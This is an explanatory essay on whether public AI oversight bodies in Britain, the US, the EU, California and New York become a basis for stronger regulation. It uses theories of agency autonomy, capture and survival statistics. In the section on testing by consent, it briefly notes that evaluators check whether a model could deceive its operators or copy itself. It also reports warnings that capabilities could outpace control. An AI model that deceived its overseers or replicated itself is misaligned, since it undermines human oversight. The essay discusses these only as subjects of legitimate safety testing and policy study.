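# Whether the government bodies created by early AI laws become a basis for stronger oversight

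## What early AI laws created and what is in dispute

Between 2023 and 2026, governments in Britain, the United States, the European Union, California and New York set up public bodies to deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some of these bodies test models, while others collect reports of accidents or write technical guidance. Outside the European Union, the early laws and executive actions placed few binding rules on the companies that build the models. Their more tangible result was offices with engineers, budgets and contacts inside the companies. The dispute is over whether these offices build up expertise and legal powers that can support stronger rules later, or whether governments underfund, rename, shrink or bypass them.

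### The main bodies

Some of the bodies are based on laws passed by a legislature, and others on executive decisions, which a minister or president can reverse without a vote.

- November 2023, United Kingdom: by executive decision, the government founded the AI Safety Institute ("the UK institute"), which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.
- 2023, United States: by executive decision, the Commerce Department founded its own AI Safety Institute ("the US center"), which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.
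- January 2024, European Union: the European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision, and the AI Act, a statute that followed later that year, gave the Commission legal powers that the office exercises.
- September 2025, California: a statute, SB 53, told the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a channel through which developers and the public report serious AI safety incidents.
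- December 2025, New York: a statute, the RAISE Act, together with amendments that the governor and legislators agreed when she signed it, provides for an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

The difference in legal footing has practical effects. The US center sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its first transformation came when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, under President Trump's direction, announced plans to reform it (NIST, 2025). This did not require a vote in Congress, and neither had the previous administration's decision to found the center.

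### What capacity consists of

State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out a policy. For a body that oversees AI, it consists of staff, money, access to models and information, legal authority, and independence. Staff means people who can do the technical work, whom AI companies also want to hire. Money pays for staff and computing power. Access means examining a model and learning what its developer knows about it, early enough for the information to be useful. Legal authority is the power to demand that access, require a report, or stop a release. Independence is the freedom to reach and publish a finding that a minister or a company dislikes.

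A body can gain on one component while it loses on another. Imagine a testing office with thirty engineers and agreements with four developers. A new minister triples the budget, and the office hires sixty more engineers. She also has her own advisers clear every report before publication, and one developer stops sending its models after a leak. The office has gained staff and money but lost independence and a quarter of its access, and it still has no legal authority. A reporter could describe the office as growing or as captured by the minister, depending on whether they looked only at its budget or only at its reports.

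The US center came close to this imaginary case in autumn 2026. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gave two predictions about the closer tie, and both could come true. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others expected the center to gain prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

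Debates about these bodies also tend to conflate four claims: that a body exists, that its staff have expertise, that it has power, and that a later law makes use of it. None of these guarantees the next. *Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the UK institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise in testing AI. It adds that the institute is not a regulator, that it depends on companies' cooperation, and that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. Three years after its founding, the institute had expertise but no power over developers, and Parliament had passed no frontier AI law that could have used it, so people who call it a success and people who complain that it has not led to regulation can both be right.

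Some of the claims can also be true while others are false in other ways. A legislature might pass a strict law but make a different agency responsible for it, leaving the experts at the original one. Or it might give an office the power to block a model's release but no staff who can judge whether the model is dangerous.

### Testing by consent

Much of this expertise comes from pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. The developer gives the testers access to an unreleased version, and they run evaluations, which are structured trials of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, listed the early priorities: whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, what harm it might do to society,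 whether determined users could break its safeguards, and whether it could deceive its operators or copy itself. The American and British bodies carried out at least one such test jointly, according to NIST's announcements.

After the testing, the developer decides what to do. Under its founding paper, the institute would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. Ministers hoped that better evidence would lead to better choices and act as an early warning.

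Governments usually get this access through voluntary agreements, in which a developer grants access it could lawfully refuse. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists making such agreements among the US center's tasks. They are quick to set up, and developers may be more candid under them than under mandatory inspection, but they can also end suddenly. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September 2026, according to Politico, the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. The institute's engineers were presumably as skilled as before, but it had no legal power to insist on access. A British statute might have helped, though it would also have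 left American companies caught between a British legal duty and a request from their own government.

### Hardening, codification and narrowing

Three kinds of change matter most in judging where a body is heading.

Hardening is the change from voluntary access to access required by law, or to a legal power to stop release. The Commons committee's report in effect lists what hardening would require in Britain. The members identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models, mandatory incident reporting, and any power to restrict or halt deployment.

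Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the science committee of the US House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to codify the US center, which means writing into statute a body that had existed only by executive decision. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, had earlier reported that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, aimed to make the center's work on evaluations and standards permanent. Permanence would help the center, which a cabinet secretary can otherwise remake by announcement. It is not the same as hardening, because a legislature can make a testing body permanent and leave the testing voluntary.

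Codifying the center would not guarantee its funding either. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, up from at most $10 million that Congress provided for 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte himself called the $20 million insufficient. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody knew yet what the center needed. He also proposed lifting a cap on how many technical experts it could hire, but withdrew that too.

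*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate House proposal from the same month, which Obernolte drew up with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would codify existing federal programs and preempt state laws, meaning that federal law would displace state law on the same subject. Depending on how far the preemption reaches, such a deal could give the federal center a firmer legal basis while removing the legal basis for the state offices.

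Narrowing, the hardest of the three to see, means cutting a body's mandate, independence or publications while the body continues to exist. The two renamings of 2025 show that a new name is poor evidence of it. When British ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security", the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treated the accompanying partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. But the minister responsible, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the country could not have the economic benefits of AI without mitigating its risks. In the American case, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

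Mandates and publications are a better guide. The US center's official description now directs its national security testing at "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also gives the center the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which fits poorly with some people's hope that the center will become a regulator. ABC News reported that by November 2026 the center had stopped publishing its research, three months after members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems no longer appeared. A halt in publication counts as narrowing under the definition above, whatever the reason.

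### Two expectations

People who see the early bodies as a basis for later rules argue that officials cannot write workable rules for a technology they do not understand, or enforce them without people who can check compliance. The UK government made this argument in 2023, when it wrote that governments could develop effective regulation only if they understood AI better than they did then. On this view, a testing body learns which risks can be measured and which company claims are accurate. When political support for stronger rules grows, legislators then have tested methods to write into law and an existing office to put in charge.

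In November 2026, the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to warn the prime minister that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He then announced four principles, including rapid reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts, and credited the institute as one of the sources of his intervention. The institute's expertise had reached the head of government, but the principles were still some way short of a law, and Burnham himself presented them as the start of a conversation.

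The opposing expectation is that these bodies are weak and easily reversed, and that they may take the place of rules. A minister can close a body that an earlier minister created by decision, and access that depends on goodwill can be withdrawn. An office that tests models also lets a government respond to public concern without requiring anything of companies. Lutnick came close to offering this openly in May 2025. In remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said that people want somewhere to go to find out whether anyone has checked a model, and added, "And we're not going to regulate it."

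That remark shows a testing office existing alongside a refusal to regulate, but not that the office caused the refusal. An administration that dislikes regulation would presumably refuse with or without one. Evidence of substitution would have to be more specific, such as legislators who were ready to vote for a binding rule but held back because the office existed. The platform view has the same difficulty, because legislators who pass a strict law after a disaster might have passed much the same law with no office to build on.

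Delay also does not settle the dispute, because those who hold the platform view can always reply that a stronger law is still coming, while sceptics can count each month without one as proof that the early bodies are a substitute for it. The answer could also differ between countries, with the platform view proving right about Britain, for example, and wrong about the United States.

### What could settle it

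Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the dispute. Theories of bureaucracy and legislation can identify the conditions under which an agency gains or loses power, but not how often those conditions occur. Statistics on agency survival can show how often agencies survive and whether those with a statute outlast those without one, but survival establishes only that a body exists.

Researchers can trace the whole sequence in historical cases. Where a small agency operated before a disaster, the record may show whether legislators later used its staff and findings or started afresh. Voluntary review schemes in medicine and biology closely resemble voluntary AI testing, and some have had decades to become binding. Selection bias is a risk, because historians write more about the small offices that became major regulators than about those that disappeared.

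The AI bodies' own record is the most direct evidence but also the shortest, at about three years. It can show hardening, codification or narrowing that has already happened, and budget and staffing figures can show whether a body is able to carry out its mandate. Advocates' arguments are weak evidence of what will happen, since many advocates want money for an institution or votes for a bill. Their arguments are more useful for identifying the assumptions the two camps disagree about, such as whether the political effort used to build an office would otherwise have gone into passing a rule.

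## Theories of why new agencies gain power or lose it

Scholars developed the main theories of how agencies gain and lose power by studying post offices, pensions, railways and trucking, mostly in the United States. None of these scholars had in mind a small office that tests products with the makers' permission, so applying their theories to one is extrapolation. The theories are still useful because each suggests different facts to watch, and in a few cases the same fact supports opposite conclusions under different theories.

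### Reputation and autonomy

*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2020, first published in 2001), a study of US executive agencies between 1862 and 1928, gives the most hopeful account for a body with few legal powers. According to *American Affairs*, the book defines bureaucratic autonomy as an agency's ability to pursue its agenda even when politicians and organized interests oppose it.

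The process starts with a bureau chief, who ranks well below a minister, recruiting able people and doing visible work well. Groups outside government come to rely on that work. If those groups are varied enough (farmers, academics and businesses, say), no single one controls the agency, and politicians of every party hear from constituents who value it. Blocking the agency then becomes politically risky, so legislators start to accept what its chief proposes. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012) lists the parcel post, the Food and Drug Act and the agricultural extension service as innovations that Carpenter traces to bureau chiefs, who often succeeded even though Congress was indifferent or hostile. Carpenter's later work takes the Food and Drug Administration as its main case.

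Carpenter and co-authors define an organization's reputation as the beliefs that several audiences hold about its capacities, intentions, history and mission. A testing body that shows its results only to ministers and the companies it tests has a reputation with very few people. On this theory, a body that publishes findings that outsiders can check and that prove correct should gain new duties even without a disaster, including from politicians who had no part in founding it. A body that stops publishing, as the US center had by November 2026, gives up its main way of winning such support, even if its budget grows.

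Samuel Kernell, a political scientist, disputed the causal story, arguing that members of Congress wanted rural mail delivery for electoral reasons and that the Post Office did not lead them to it. Carpenter replied in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). The disagreement is hard to settle because an agency that persuades politicians looks much the same from outside as one that does what they already wanted. The relevant cases are those where the two sides disagreed at first and the agency got its way. The theory is also hard to apply to AI because the old agencies served people in every county, while a testing institute has no obvious group of beneficiaries like the farmers who got their parcels delivered.

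### Policy feedback

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviews research on policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics. A policy gives some people money, status or access, and they organize to keep it. For instance, after Congress made Civil War pensions more generous, veterans mobilized to demand even better ones. Pierson expected such effects to matter most in fields where interest groups are not yet well established, because a small early advantage can reinforce itself. AI policy in 2023 was arguably such a field. If the theory holds there, the researchers and evaluation firms whose work depends on government testing should lobby for it.

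Feedback also works through the skills a government has built up under earlier policies. Pierson cites research on the Depression, when Sweden could build on its existing public works programs to adopt Keynesian policies, which use public spending to revive demand. Britain's administration was built around unemployment insurance and was much better suited to paying more benefits than to creating jobs. In the 1970s, American officials who wanted the government to intervene in energy exploration found that earlier policies had left them with little expertise to build on.

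These cases partly support the view that early AI bodies can be a basis for later rules. Britain in the 1930s had a particular kind of capacity and used it. Similarly, a government with a good testing office will find it easy to order more tests, but that may do little to help it license developers or inspect data centers.

Habits of thought can have the same effect. Pierson quotes Hugh Heclo's finding that once British and Swedish policymakers had adopted social insurance, they came to treat it as the "natural" answer to other risks to income. Similarly, officials who have run voluntary testing for three years may respond to new dangers with more voluntary testing, a form of feedback that would work against the hardening of oversight.

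A policy is hardest to reverse when people have made large commitments that depend on it. Ronald Reagan could not privatize American public pensions, because current workers would have had to pay for both their parents' retirement and their own. Margaret Thatcher faced a much less mature scheme and moved British pensions a long way towards private provision. Voluntary AI testing looks more like the British case, since a developer that stopped sending models to a government would lose very little of what it had invested. Shared testing standards might be an exception, if many companies built their own procedures around them.

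Pierson thought the effects of policies on government officials were the least well established of those he reviewed, and he complained that scholars had collected persuasive examples without showing how often such effects occur. He did suggest that policies build specialized administrative skills mainly where carrying them out is intrusive and complex, and examining frontier models seems to fit that description. But policies also mobilize opponents. The American regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied across many industries at once, and businesses that had seldom cooperated formed or revived joint lobbies to resist them.

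### Policy windows

John Kingdon's theory, from his 1984 book, concerns periods of rapid change, whereas feedback is slow. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe its three streams of activity as problems, policies and politics. Officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and elections and public moods change, each largely independently of the others. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three streams. A sudden and visible disaster, called a focusing event, can open one.

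According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), solutions may have to exist before policymakers turn to a problem, because attention often moves elsewhere before anyone can work out options from scratch. Most windows of opportunity for policy change close before anyone uses them. In a passage quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, Kingdon's successful "policy entrepreneurs" therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". A testing office with written protocols, a draft reporting rule and staff who can explain both to a committee would be in that position. If the theory is right, a law passed in the months after an AI disaster should resemble something the office had already prepared.

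But a trade association with a finished preemption bill can use the same window as the office. The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists the belief that someone has fixed the problem among the things that close a window. An existing testing institute could encourage that belief, so the same office might supply the draft of a rule or remove the pressure to pass one. Kingdon's theory allows for both outcomes but doesn't indicate which is more likely. It is also much easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because the best evidence that a window was open is usually that a law passed.

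### Design by opponents

The political scientist Terry Moe was much less hopeful about what happens when a legislature creates an agency. "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," he wrote in a 1989 chapter quoted in Wikisum's study notes, *Moe*.

In Moe's account, the interest group that wins a new agency knows that its opponents may be in power in a few years, so it protects the agency with rigid rules and procedures that it would never choose on technical grounds. The losing group usually has enough votes to demand a compromise, and it uses them to weaken the agency by asking for rights of appeal, opportunities for delay, ways for politicians to intervene, and a requirement that the agency justify its decisions by "objective" assessments of their consequences. Presidents then add arrangements of their own to gain control. For the Occupational Safety and Health Administration,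 labor unions insisted on provisions to force the agency to act, while business secured a fragmented structure. Moe thought these first choices normally last longer and matter more than any made later.

A statute both burdens an agency and protects it. Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* points out that because passing an American law is hard and blocking one is fairly easy, a coalition too weak to create an agency can still be strong enough to save it. The British and American testing bodies were created by executive decision, so they began without a statute's burdens or its protection.

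Moe's theory implies that such a body is most at risk when it is written into law, because its opponents then get their first say in its design. The theory predicts bills that make a testing center permanent but limit its hiring, add appeals, or require it to prove harm before it may act. It also makes the unanimous committee vote for the US center in June 2026 less reassuring, since companies had little reason to fight a bill that left testing voluntary. A bill to let the center stop a release would be a better test of support.

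The theory is hard to apply because an agency's supporters and opponents can ask for the same thing. Both want court-like procedures, supporters to keep politicians out and opponents to slow the agency down. The text of a statute does not show which side added the procedures, so finding out requires the drafting history. The existing cap on technical experts at the US center, for example, is the kind of limit an opponent would want, but that does not mean an opponent asked for it.

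### Capture

George Stigler argues in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, "as a rule", regulation "is acquired by the industry". He reasons that governments have the power to coerce, which even the largest firm lacks, and that firms can use this power to keep out rivals, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Each firm stands to gain a great deal from a favorable rule, while each voter loses too little to make finding out worth the trouble. Political parties need votes and money, and the industry can supply both in return for such rules. Later writers call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

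Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also cited truck weight limits from the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the 48 states, he found looser weight limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail hauls were longer, so trucks threatened railroads less.

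A strict version of the theory implies that industry has little reason to capture a voluntary testing body, because the body has no coercive power to offer. Industry should take a serious interest once the body is about to gain that power. Large developers might then favor tests that they already pass and that a new entrant could not afford. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of the theory by the economist Sam Peltzman. He points out that some rules with real benefits also weighed more heavily on small firms than on large ones, including requirements to prove that drugs are safe and effective and the banking reforms of 2010. Exempting small developers would not rule out capture, however. Stigler observed that small firms often get more from regulators than their market share would suggest, and showed that the smallest oil refiners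 received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, against 3.8% for the largest.

A second route to capture requires no coercive power. Pierson notes that when a policy can succeed only with information and skilled people that an industry controls, the industry gains influence over the policy. A voluntary testing body is in this position from its first day, because it needs the companies' models, their knowledge of those models and, often, their former employees. Even without bribes or threats, a director who wants to see the next model has a reason to word a finding gently. The signs of such capture would be softened reports, long delays before publication and subjects that the body never seems to study.

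Marver Bernstein, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), described a slower process. A commission is created in response to public anger and starts out energetic. The public then loses interest while the industry keeps paying attention, and the commission ends up spending its days with the firms it regulates and seeing matters as they do. In the history of a captured agency, Bernstein would therefore expect a vigorous early period, while Stigler would look for the industry's influence in the founding law.

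Cary Coglianese objects in ProMarket that Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong. The best evidence for this may come from Stigler's own examples. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most of them opposed it, and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board. It opened up trucking in 1980. An industry that controlled its regulator should have been able to prevent this. Stigler's theory does allow for such changes, since he held that a commission changes only when its political support changes. But it doesn't explain when that will happen, so it is a weak guide to the future of any one agency.

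### Change without repeal

Agencies often change after their founding without a major vote. In *Explaining Institutional Change*, the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguish four ways institutions change. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones. In layering, lawmakers add new rules while keeping the old ones. In drift, the rules stay the same, but their effect changes because the world does. In conversion, the people in charge use existing rules or organizations for a new purpose.

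Which of these to expect depends on how easily defenders of the status quo can veto a change and how much discretion officials have in applying the rules. The theory predicts conversion where vetoes are weak and discretion is wide, conditions that fit a testing body founded by executive decision. It predicts drift where vetoes are strong and discretion is wide, and layering where vetoes are strong and discretion is narrow. Displacement is most likely where vetoes are weak and discretion is narrow.

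Codification strengthens the vetoes, so it may protect a body from conversion but leave it exposed to drift. Suppose a statute tells an office to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and developers then learn to build equally dangerous models with less. The office would test a smaller share of the dangerous models each year, even though nobody had weakened the law. Opponents may be able to block an amendment that would fix this, just as the office's defenders can block one that would weaken it.

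These categories are more useful for describing change than for proving what caused it, and observers can place the same event in different categories. Those who think the UK institute's original purpose was to protect the public from all kinds of AI harm will call its turn to security a conversion, while those who think it was always about catastrophic misuse will see hardly any change.

Eric Patashnik studies reforms that are weakened or undone after they pass. The 2012 election saved President Obama's health and banking laws from repeal for the time being, but Patashnik and Julian Zelizer thought both were still vulnerable because they had powerful opponents, much of their implementation lay ahead, and most Americans could not yet see the benefits. Patashnik's earlier book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) contrasted the tax reform of 1986, to which later Congresses added many new exceptions, with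 airline deregulation, which lasted because it removed the old regulator and led airlines to reorganize their business around open competition.

A testing body does badly by this standard. Its greatest success would be preventing an accident, which voters would not see, and few companies have changed much about how they operate because of it. But while it has no powers, it threatens nobody's profits, so it may escape the organized opposition that undid other reforms. Patashnik's theory fits laws that take something away from someone, and would apply more strongly to a testing body that had gained the power to delay a release.

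### When the same fact points both ways

Industry support is the clearest example of evidence that fits rival theories. OpenAI, for example, has called for more funding for the US center. A reader of Carpenter or Pierson can count this as growth, since the center has won over an audience with influence in Congress. A reader of Stigler will ask what the company expects in return. The company's later behavior might show which reading is right. If it keeps supporting the center after an embarrassing finding, or supports compulsory testing, that would be hard to explain as capture, unless the tests shut out smaller rivals. Stigler's theory fits much better if the company's support depends on testing staying voluntary or on Congress preempting stricter state laws.

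Closeness to political leaders is nearly as ambiguous. In October 2026, the American administration planned to bring a testing body's senior officials into the White House. Kingdon's theory suggests that such a move helps the body, because its officials will be near the decision when a policy window opens. Moe would see a president taking control, and Carpenter's theory gives reason to worry that other audiences will stop trusting the body's test results. The useful evidence is whether the body later publishes anything the White House would have preferred to keep quiet.

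The table applies the same approach to other evidence. A single sign proves little, and a body can show signs from more than one column.

| Evidence | Growth | Narrowing | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A law compels access or lets the body delay a release | A law or order removes subjects from its mandate or adds approval steps | A law imposes tests that large developers already pass and entrants cannot afford |
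| Findings | It publishes unwelcome results that outsiders can check | It stops publishing, or political appointees clear its reports | It softens or omits results about companies whose access it needs |
| Industry support | Companies still back it after an adverse finding | Companies lose interest, and nobody defends its budget | Companies back it only while testing is voluntary or if stricter laws fall |
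| Staff | Experts stay, and recruits come from several fields | Experts leave, and the body does not replace them | Experts move back and forth between the body and the companies it tests |
| After a serious incident | Legislators adopt its proposals and put it in charge | Legislators give the work to another agency | Legislators adopt the industry's draft and cite voluntary tests as sufficient |

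## Statistical studies of how long agencies last

Political scientists have counted enough closed American agencies to check some of these theories, at least on survival. They began counting to test the common belief that government agencies almost never close.

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies inside the US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. About 15% of the 1923 group had disappeared, and Kaufman concluded that agencies can die but are generally very durable. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) looked at 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The article prints this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. A slightly revised dataset in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design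 for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) has 250 endings among 423 agencies, also 59%.

### Why the two counts differ

Much of the gap probably comes from how Kaufman sampled. His two snapshots miss any agency that opened and closed between them, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950, and short-lived agencies are the most likely to be missed this way. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be more likely to be closed. Lewis describes Kaufman's result as 27 terminations among 421 agencies, or 6%. The 15% figure is better because the 421 include agencies that entered the sample only in 1973 and had hardly any time to close.

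The studies also cover different periods. Lewis points out that agencies founded before 1933 were more likely to have been created by statute, which would have made them harder to close. He also suspects that people overestimate how long old agencies lasted because they remember the survivors and forget bodies that were abolished, such as the US Shipping Board.

To decide which agencies had died, Lewis started from the government's own list of terminated agencies and removed those that had only changed their name or moved whole to another department. An agency counts as dead if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and part of its work carried on. This rule counts many reorganizations as deaths that the staff involved might not have seen as the end of their agency.

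### From yearly risk to the chance of survival

A figure of 59% is hard to apply to a three-year-old office, because it combines agencies that had fifty years to close with others that had two. Researchers therefore use the hazard rate, the chance that an agency open at the start of a year will close during that year. Multiplying together the yearly chances of survival gives the survival curve, which shows the share of agencies still open at each age.

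Some agencies were still open when the data end, so their full lifetimes are unknown. Statisticians call this censoring. An agency that opened at the start of 1990 and was still open at the end of 1997 lasted at least eight years, but the data don't show how much longer. Dropping such agencies would make lifetimes look too short, and so would treating them as if they all closed in 1997. Survival methods include the eight years without assuming when the agency closed.

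Lewis's data contain 6,550 agency-years, one for each calendar year in which an agency existed. With 251 deaths, the average annual hazard is

251 ÷ 6,550 ≈ 0.038, or 3.8%.

An agency facing that risk has a 96.2% chance of getting through any one year. If the risk stayed the same every year, its chances would be

- five years: 0.962⁵ ≈ 0.82, or 82%
- ten years: 0.962¹⁰ ≈ 0.68, or 68%

At the yearly rate in Lewis's data, nearly a third of agencies would close within a decade. Kaufman found that 15% of a group of agencies closed over fifty years, which implies an annual rate of only about 0.3%, less than a tenth of Lewis's.

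### Age and deficits

An agency's risk of being closed changes with its age. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die, which would make the risk highest in the first year. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) proposed instead that the risk starts low, rises as bad news accumulates, and falls once the worst agencies have gone. They argued that politicians learn whether an agency is any good mainly from rare events, such as a scandal or a safety failure, and wait for more evidence before acting because closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse.

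They tested this on Lewis's data without the temporary agencies, which left 398, 227 of which had ended. The risk that a surviving agency would end peaked at about five years. The exact peak is uncertain because the risks in the second and fifth years are statistically indistinguishable, and the difference between the first and fifth years is barely significant at the 10% level. The evidence against Downs's steady decline is stronger than the evidence for a peak in any particular year. The US center and the UK institute both turned three in November 2026, so on these estimates neither has clearly passed the period of highest risk.

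Carpenter and Lewis also found that, contrary to the usual assumption, agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was larger. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay for severance and relocation and reassign duties that the law still requires. This gives a small testing office little protection, because it has few staff to compensate or relocate and, if its testing is voluntary, there may be no legal duty to reassign.

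### Statute and insulation

According to Lewis's 2002 article, agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. Kaufman had found no difference. A statute helps partly because the president cannot close the agency alone, and partly because the agency can win supporters on the congressional committees that authorize its work as well as those that fund it. In the example above, halving the annual risk would raise the chance of surviving ten years from 68% to 82%. Lewis's 2004 article, which separates the effect of a statute from that of other legal protections, gives a smaller advantage of 10 to 15 percentage points after fifteen years.

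Those other protections are forms of insulation, meaning legal features that limit the president's control over an agency. Congress can give an agency's leaders fixed terms, require a balance of political parties among them, or exempt the agency from normal review by the White House budget office. The estimates below compare agencies that have each feature with those that do not.

| Feature | Agencies with it, of 423 | Estimated chance of surviving fifty years |
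|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | About 178 | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Exemption from normal budget review | 39 | Close to 60%, against 20% |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 59 | About 35%, against 25% |
| Party balance among leaders | 23 | More than twice as high |

These numbers are less certain than they look. The data cover 52 years, so only agencies founded in the first two or three years could have reached fifty within that period, and the rest of each estimate comes from the model. The result for fixed terms is the weakest and becomes statistically insignificant in some versions of the model. Lewis also could not tell which agencies received the budget exemption when they were created and which received it later. An agency has to survive long enough to receive a late exemption, and this alone would make the exemption look more protective than it is.

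Lewis's data also contain no estimate of the effect of codifying an existing agency, which is what the bills on the US center would do. He recorded how each agency began, so an office that a cabinet secretary founded and Congress later wrote into law would still count as a product of executive action. It seems reasonable to expect some benefit from codification, but Congress presumably writes statutes for agencies it already wants to keep, and that support may explain part of the measured advantage. Lewis controlled for an agency's size, its type of work and whether one party controlled both branches when it began, but not for how much members of Congress cared about it.

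Regulatory agencies also lasted longer, with an estimated 48% chance of reaching fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies. Stigler's followers could attribute this to the industry's interest in keeping its regulator, and Carpenter's to the support an agency wins through its work. The result suggests that gaining legal powers, besides being useful in itself, might make a testing body more likely to survive. Putting a board in charge doesn't seem to help an agency last unless the board has fixed terms and party balance. Without these, agencies run by boards or commissions were less durable than those under a single head.

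### A change of party

The statistics support Moe's theory that the losers in the fight over an agency's creation will attack it once they gain power. Lewis found that an agency's annual risk of termination rose by about 67% when the president came from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because the agency's defenders then had no branch of government from which to protect it.

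Agencies were most at risk when control passed completely from one party to the other. Lewis puts the combined increase in risk at 236%, which is close to the sum of the separate percentages. But effects in this kind of model multiply, and multiplying the published coefficients gives an increase of about 385%, or almost five times the risk.

The US center met some of these conditions in 2025. It was created under a Democratic president and now faced a Republican one whose party also controlled Congress. The House majority was not new, since Republicans had held it since 2023. The first two effects alone would have made the center's annual risk a little over three times that of a similar office with a friendly president and a divided government. This is a rough extrapolation from mostly larger agencies, but it makes the center's survival through 2025 more notable.

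Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, tracked federal programs rather than agencies. They found that programs were commonly terminated or restructured and that their funding changed substantially after enactment. They argue that a Congress is most likely to cut, transform or end inherited programs when its partisan makeup differs greatly from that of the Congress that enacted them. If so, a statute protects an agency least after a large electoral swing, when the agency most needs protection.

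Britain has fewer obstacles to reorganization, and ministers' personal interests seem to matter a good deal there. Its executive agencies run government services at arm's length from ministers. Between 1989 and 2012, new ministers tended to close the agencies their predecessors had created, especially those that attracted heavy media coverage. Missing performance targets was not associated with a higher risk of closure, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that relied less on the annual budget were somewhat less likely to be closed.

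The British evidence gives reason to doubt that good work will protect the UK institute. It does not refute Carpenter's theory, which is about reputation among outside groups, because official targets may measure that reputation badly. But the finding on media coverage suggests that being well known can also put an agency at risk. The institute, which a Conservative government founded, did survive the change to a Labour government in 2024.

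### Agencies that are alive on paper

These datasets can count an agency as terminated even when the policy it carried out was strengthened. The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 counts as one termination. The creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration counts as four because it replaced four narcotics agencies, even though it reflected a stronger federal commitment to drug enforcement. Lewis notes that the government almost always transferred a terminated agency's functions to another body. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who study Britain, also distinguish between ending a policy and ending the agency that carries it out.

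The opposite error, counting an agency as surviving when it has stopped functioning, is more worrying for AI oversight. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead" while it still exists in law. They mention the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board as arguable examples, but did not count such cases as terminations because they considered them rare and often a step towards formal closure. An office that had lost most of its staff would therefore still count as surviving. Tracking appropriations, as Berry and colleagues did for programs, would catch some of these cases but would miss an office that kept its funding and stopped publishing.

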